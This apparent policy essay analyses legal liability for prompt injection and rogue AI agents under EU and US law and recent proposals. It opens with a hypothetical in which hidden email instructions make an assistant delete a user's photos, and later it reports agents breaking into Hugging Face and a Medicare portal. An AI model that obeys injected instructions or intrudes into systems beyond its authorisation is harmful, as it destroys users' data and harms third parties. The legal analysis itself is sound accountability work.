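Suppose a consumer subscribes to an assistant that organises her email and files. A small company built it on a large provider's model, and both companies released their products in January 2027. A stranger sends her an email containing hidden instructions, the model follows them, and the assistant deletes the only copies of her family photos. A specialist charges her €900 to recover them.

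Her loss qualifies because she lost private data and had to pay to restore it. She would have no claim for the photos if she had even occasionally used them for freelance work, and she would have no material loss if she could have restored them from a free backup.

She then has to show that the assistant was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A court must consider foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. The app maker can't rely on its warnings about prompt injection, because under the recitals a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. It could still argue that the public isn't entitled to expect perfect resistance to prompt injection, since every current model sometimes fails. That argument is serious as a defense of the model, but weaker as a defense of an assistant that deletes irreplaceable files without asking.

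Test results showing that a rival model has a much lower attack success rate would help her, but they wouldn't be enough to prove a defect, because the directive doesn't allow a court to find a product defective solely because a better one exists.

She may have trouble proving what happened inside the assistant. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if they don't. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her loss, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity and don't require her to explain how the AI system works. The companies can rebut these presumptions.

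The app maker is liable for the whole assistant, including any defective component it built in. The model provider is also liable if a defect in its model made the assistant defective. If both are liable, she can collect the full €900 from either one, and the stranger's part in the attack doesn't reduce what they owe. Neither company can use a contract to limit her claim. If the provider is based outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative.

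The provider's best defence is that the assistant was defective because of the app maker's design or instructions, which is the legal version of the vendors' argument that prompt injection is an application problem. This defence would be persuasive if the app maker had let the model delete files permanently without confirmation, and less persuasive if the assistant had sensible limits and the model was unusually vulnerable to prompt injection.

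Another defence protects companies from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered, given the state of scientific knowledge. It won't cover prompt injection, because researchers have written about it since 2022, and the defence excludes discoverable defects even if nobody could fix them. A provider also can't easily argue that an attack is new, because a manufacturer that still controls its software remains liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

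If the app maker pays, it can try to recover the money from the model provider under national law. The ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person, so the provider's standard cap might still apply between the two companies. The directive expressly allows small software suppliers to have their business customers waive this right. An app maker could argue that a supplier as big as OpenAI therefore shouldn't get the same protection, but the directive doesn't settle this.

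The dates may complicate early cases. If an assistant launched in 2027 contains a model released in 2026, the new directive would cover the app maker, but the provider might argue that the old one covers its model.

### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act reaches the model

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates the security of software and connected devices sold in the EU. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. Prompt injection fits this definition whether or not a vendor accepts it under its bug bounty program.

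It is harder to tell whether the model belongs to a product that the Act covers. The Act covers desktop applications such as Cursor. It also covers remote processing that a product needs, but only if the product's manufacturer designed that processing or had it designed under the manufacturer's responsibility. Anthropic's hosted model is therefore probably part of a desktop app that Anthropic sells, but probably not part of Cursor's app when that app calls it. A model offered only as an online service isn't normally a product by itself, though a company that commercially supplies a downloadable model may have to treat it as one. The Act probably doesn't cover the retailer's website assistant at all. The Act could therefore apply to a flaw in one application but not to the same flaw in another.

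Article 13 requires manufacturers to check third-party components before using them. If they find a vulnerability in one, they must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and address it in their own product. For example, if a downloadable model in a coding tool follows instructions written in invisible characters, the tool's maker would have to tell the model's developer and could meanwhile strip the characters out. This would partly close the gap left by bug bounties, under which a deployer can fix its own application without telling anyone. These duties don't begin until 11 December 2027.

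The reporting duty already applies. Under Article 14, *Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, a manufacturer must notify the authorities of any actively exploited vulnerability it learns of in its product. The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and tell them how to reduce the damage. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the duty covers products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports, but doesn't require companies to search their old products for flaws.

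"Actively exploited" means a malicious actor has used the flaw. Guan's demonstration against the GitHub agents wouldn't have triggered a report even if the duty had been in force, because Guan was a researcher testing them. A real theft of keys through the same agents could trigger one, and users who had installed an old version would then receive a direct warning.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

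California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. This prevents both providers and deployers from using the argument that a tribunal understood Air Canada to be making about its chatbot.

It doesn't create a new right to compensation or divide a loss between defendants. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. If the retailer's customer sued in California, the provider could blame the retailer's permissions and the retailer could blame the provider's training, but they couldn't both blame the model and leave the customer with nobody to sue.

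### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it would cover losses that the EU directive leaves out.

A person who alleges a defective design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Comparisons between models would be valuable evidence of this.

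Deployers get much more protection. They are liable as developers only if they substantially modify the product or intentionally misuse it. Using it as the developer intended counts as neither. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the court must dismiss a deployer that did neither of these things. If the developer is insolvent or out of reach, the deployer can be liable in its place and may then seek repayment from the developer.

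This rule would protect a retailer that bought a finished assistant and carelessly connected it to every customer's record, if the seller had intended that use. The experiments on containment suggest that this protection is too broad, because limiting access is often the most dependable precaution. The retailer might still be liable under state law, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

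A retailer that coded its own assistant would probably be a developer under the bill, and so would the company that trained the model. The bill has rules for sharing fault between a developer and a deployer but none for sharing it between two developers. It is also unclear whether a company can sue, because the headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer" but the section on who may bring a case lists only government lawyers and individuals.

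The bill's rules on contracts would matter more to small deployers. A developer couldn't use its contracts to waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm that the bill covers. A liability cap of one year's fees and an arbitration requirement would both be open to challenge.

PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, still listed the bill as "Introduced" on 30 August 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

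### The senators' push in autumn 2026

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents made liability more urgent. In mid-September, senators were discussing a draft that would create a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Depending on its wording, the override could remove California's rule without giving injured people anything in return.

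Hawley then joined the Democratic senator Chris Murphy in proposing the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives a lower threshold for developers. They would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage.

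"Should have known" is close to ordinary negligence and much easier to prove than recklessness. Either version would help with the problem that nobody intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems or Australia's Medicare portal. The proposal concerns hacking, so it would do little for someone whose assistant invented a refund.

Accounts differ on whether the bill has been introduced. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described it a day later as a plan.

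At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm proposed letting consumers sue both developers and deployers when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. LaCasse reports that Ohm also wanted both to be strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths connected with such attacks. Ohm thought existing law could partly address these harms, since courts have long adapted negligence and similar principles to new situations.

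A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and are preparing further bills on testing, consumer safeguards and company liability. They will control Congress from January but will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

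### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a new statute because it already has the power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported in October that the agency had demanded documents from both companies. The agency later sought testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

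An inquiry isn't a finding that either company broke the law. If the FTC brought a case, it could charge a provider with deception for exaggerating its model's resistance to attacks. To prove unfairness, the agency would have to show substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Shoppers can't avoid a flaw in a model chosen by a retailer, so the FTC could fairly easily show that the harm wasn't reasonably avoidable. The FTC could require a company to change its practices for everyone, but such an order wouldn't necessarily compensate a retailer for last year's leak.

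### Objections to liability

Opponents mainly object that liability would slow American AI companies while China catches up. Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China at the September hearing. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, objected that the AI LEAD Act and a related bill would make companies spend more time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools" before release.

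In a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the sponsors reply that the bill wouldn't stop companies from innovating and would give them a reason to make safer systems. Some delay is still likely, and the harm would depend on which products it affected. But Chinese companies would face the same liability when they sold in the United States, and the AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint a representative there to accept legal papers. The objection is therefore stronger for research and exports than for competition for American customers.

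The law firm Barnes & Thornburg raises a concern about the fairness of the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) because it would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Companies that set their prices and insurance under the old rules could reasonably object. Congress could solve this by covering only products released after the law takes effect, as the EU directive does.

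Companies can also argue that they have already made voluntary commitments. On 29 September, AI executives signed a White House document that set out controls and audits and made each company responsible for developing its technology safely. Trump called it "morally binding". At the hearing the next day, Senator Andy Kim doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough. A moral commitment might well improve testing, but an injured customer cannot enforce it in court.

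An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company wanted to work with Hawley and others on a federal law that "materially raises the safety bar". The statement leaves OpenAI's position on liability unclear, since a company can support safety standards and still oppose paying for harm that occurs despite them.

### The law as of early December 2026

| Law or proposal | Party | Duty or rule | Status |
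|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Model provider | Document the model for builders; test and reduce systemic risks in the most capable models | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Provider of a high-risk system, often the application's builder | Withstand errors and manipulation, including attacks on model flaws | Delayed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
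| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of the product and of defective components | Compensate individuals for injury, property damage and loss of private data | Covers products released from 9 December 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturer of the software product | Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and inform users | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | Manufacturer of the software product | Check components, report their flaws to whoever maintains them, and deal with vulnerabilities | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
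| California AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | No defence that the AI acted autonomously | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| FTC's power over unfair or deceptive practices | Providers and deployers | Don't mislead consumers or cause them unfair harm | In force; inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic under way |
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers; deployers that modify or misuse a product | Compensate for harm from defects, careless design and poor warnings | Introduced in September 2025, not law |
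| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | Proposed in autumn 2026, not law |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Easier lawsuits by third parties | Proposed in October 2026, not law |
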